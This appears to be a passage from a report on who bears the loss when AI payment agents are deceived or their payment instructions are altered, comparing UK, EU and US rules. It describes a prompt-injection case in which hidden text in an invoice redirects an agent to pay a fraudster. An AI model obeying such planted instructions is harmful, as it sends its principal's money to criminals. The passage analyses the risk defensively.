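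| Stablecoin | Nobody, once the transfer is final; the issuer may be able to freeze the tokens | Minutes | The thief has exchanged the tokens, and a freeze doesn't return them |

A card is therefore the safest of the three ways to pay an unfamiliar laptop seller. The company can also object to a stablecoin payment held in escrow if it notices the problem before the seller collects the money.

### Who bears the loss

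The law often treats a payment by a deceived agent differently from one that someone changed after approval. No country discussed here seems to have settled the rules for agents, so the table gives the likely legal position of a medium-sized company under rules written for people.

| | Deceived agent | Message changed after approval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UK | The company, because it is too large for the APP refund rules | The bank, if the payment was unauthorised and the contract doesn't provide otherwise |
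| EU | The company, unless the bank failed to carry out a required payee check | The bank, on the same conditions as in the UK |
| US | The company | The company, if the bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure; there are exceptions |

Consent is the main issue in recovering money in the UK. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a December 2026 commentary from a London security think tank, describes a very small business whose agent pays invoices below GBP 1,000. Hidden text in one invoice gives new bank details, and the agent pays the fraudster. Neither of the two routes to a refund clearly covers this payment.

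One way to recover money is to claim that the payment was unauthorised. The Payment Services Regulations 2017 treat a payment as authorised only if the payer consented, but consent can be given in advance. The bank can argue that the business consented when it gave the agent the job. The business can reply that it agreed to pay invoices, not to follow a criminal's instructions. RUSI distinguishes authority to pay existing suppliers at verified accounts from freedom to choose recipients, which suggests that a company should put the narrower authority in writing. It should also agree that limit with the bank, because the regulations tie consent to the procedure agreed between the payer and the bank.

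The second route is the APP refund. The rules require that the fraudster "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer", but here the fraudster deceived software. The law firm Freshfields (2026) suggests that regulators might apply the scheme by analogy, in which case the sending bank would usually pay. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, expects that the scheme will need extending to cover manipulated agents. The wording favours Pinsent Masons' view, although a refund would fit the scheme's purpose, because the customer loses money to the same criminal whether the customer or the software is deceived.

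Banks have reason to resist. Hogan Lovells warns that customers could receive the goods and then claim "my agent did it but I didn't ask them to", leaving the payment firm to refund a purchase it can't prove they authorised. The law firm suggests that lawmakers may need to divide such losses more fairly. *Why AI payments could trigger the next consumer crisis* (2025), an opinion piece in Payment Expert, proposes that the companies that build and profit from the AI share the loss. That would give them a reason to prevent prompt injection, which a bank can't do. But an AI developer can't control whether a customer's payment server checks signatures, so dividing the loss fairly would depend on the records described above.

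The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) plans a framework for agents' identity, delegated authority and accountability, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). In November the FCA published its expectations for firms, which Albu summarises in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026). The FCA is mainly concerned about agents that start moving money or making financial decisions at speed. A week later, RUSI still described refunds as a grey area.

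EU law has a similar rule on consent. It also treats a transfer as correctly executed if the bank used the IBAN it received, even if that IBAN was wrong. The bank must still make reasonable efforts to recover the money. Since October 2025, a euro-area bank that skips a required payee check has had to refund the payer if the money goes to the wrong account as a result. A company that opts out of the check for its payment files gives up this right to a refund for the payments in them. The law firm Ashurst considers it unclear who is liable when an AI agent exceeds or misreads its instructions.

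If someone changed the message after approval, the company can argue in the UK and the EU that it never consented to that payment. A signed instruction showing the original IBAN is strong evidence. If a licensed payment initiation service introduced the change, the bank normally refunds the customer first and then recovers the money from that service. An API router or an ordinary tool server has no such duty, so the company depends on its contract with the operator. Larger businesses can agree with their bank to give up some of these protections, including the 13-month reporting period, and should check whether they have.

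In the US, business transfers mostly come under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which the states have adopted. A bank that followed an agreed, commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith can usually hold the customer to the payment, unless the customer proves that the criminal didn't get in through the customer's own people or systems. If the customer sends its order through an outside communication system, the law generally treats that system as the customer's agent, so an order altered there counts as the customer's. The loss can shift to the bank if it didn't follow a procedure for detecting errors that would have caught the change. An agreement that the bank will verify the customer's signature on every IBAN could therefore make the bank bear the loss if it skips that check.

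Consumers have stronger rights over electronic transfers from their accounts, but a transfer by someone they gave access to generally counts as authorised until they tell the bank to stop it. It is uncertain whether this rule covers AI agents. An agent can't pay for its own mistakes because US law doesn't hold software responsible, as PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) explains.

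The company can settle part of this by contract before anything goes wrong. Ashfords describes chains of suppliers in which each supplier presents itself as a limited technical intermediary and every contract assigns responsibility to someone else. The company should require each operator that can read invoice 4417 in plain text to accept liability for changes made on its systems, keep its records for at least as long as a claim remains possible, and hand them over on request.
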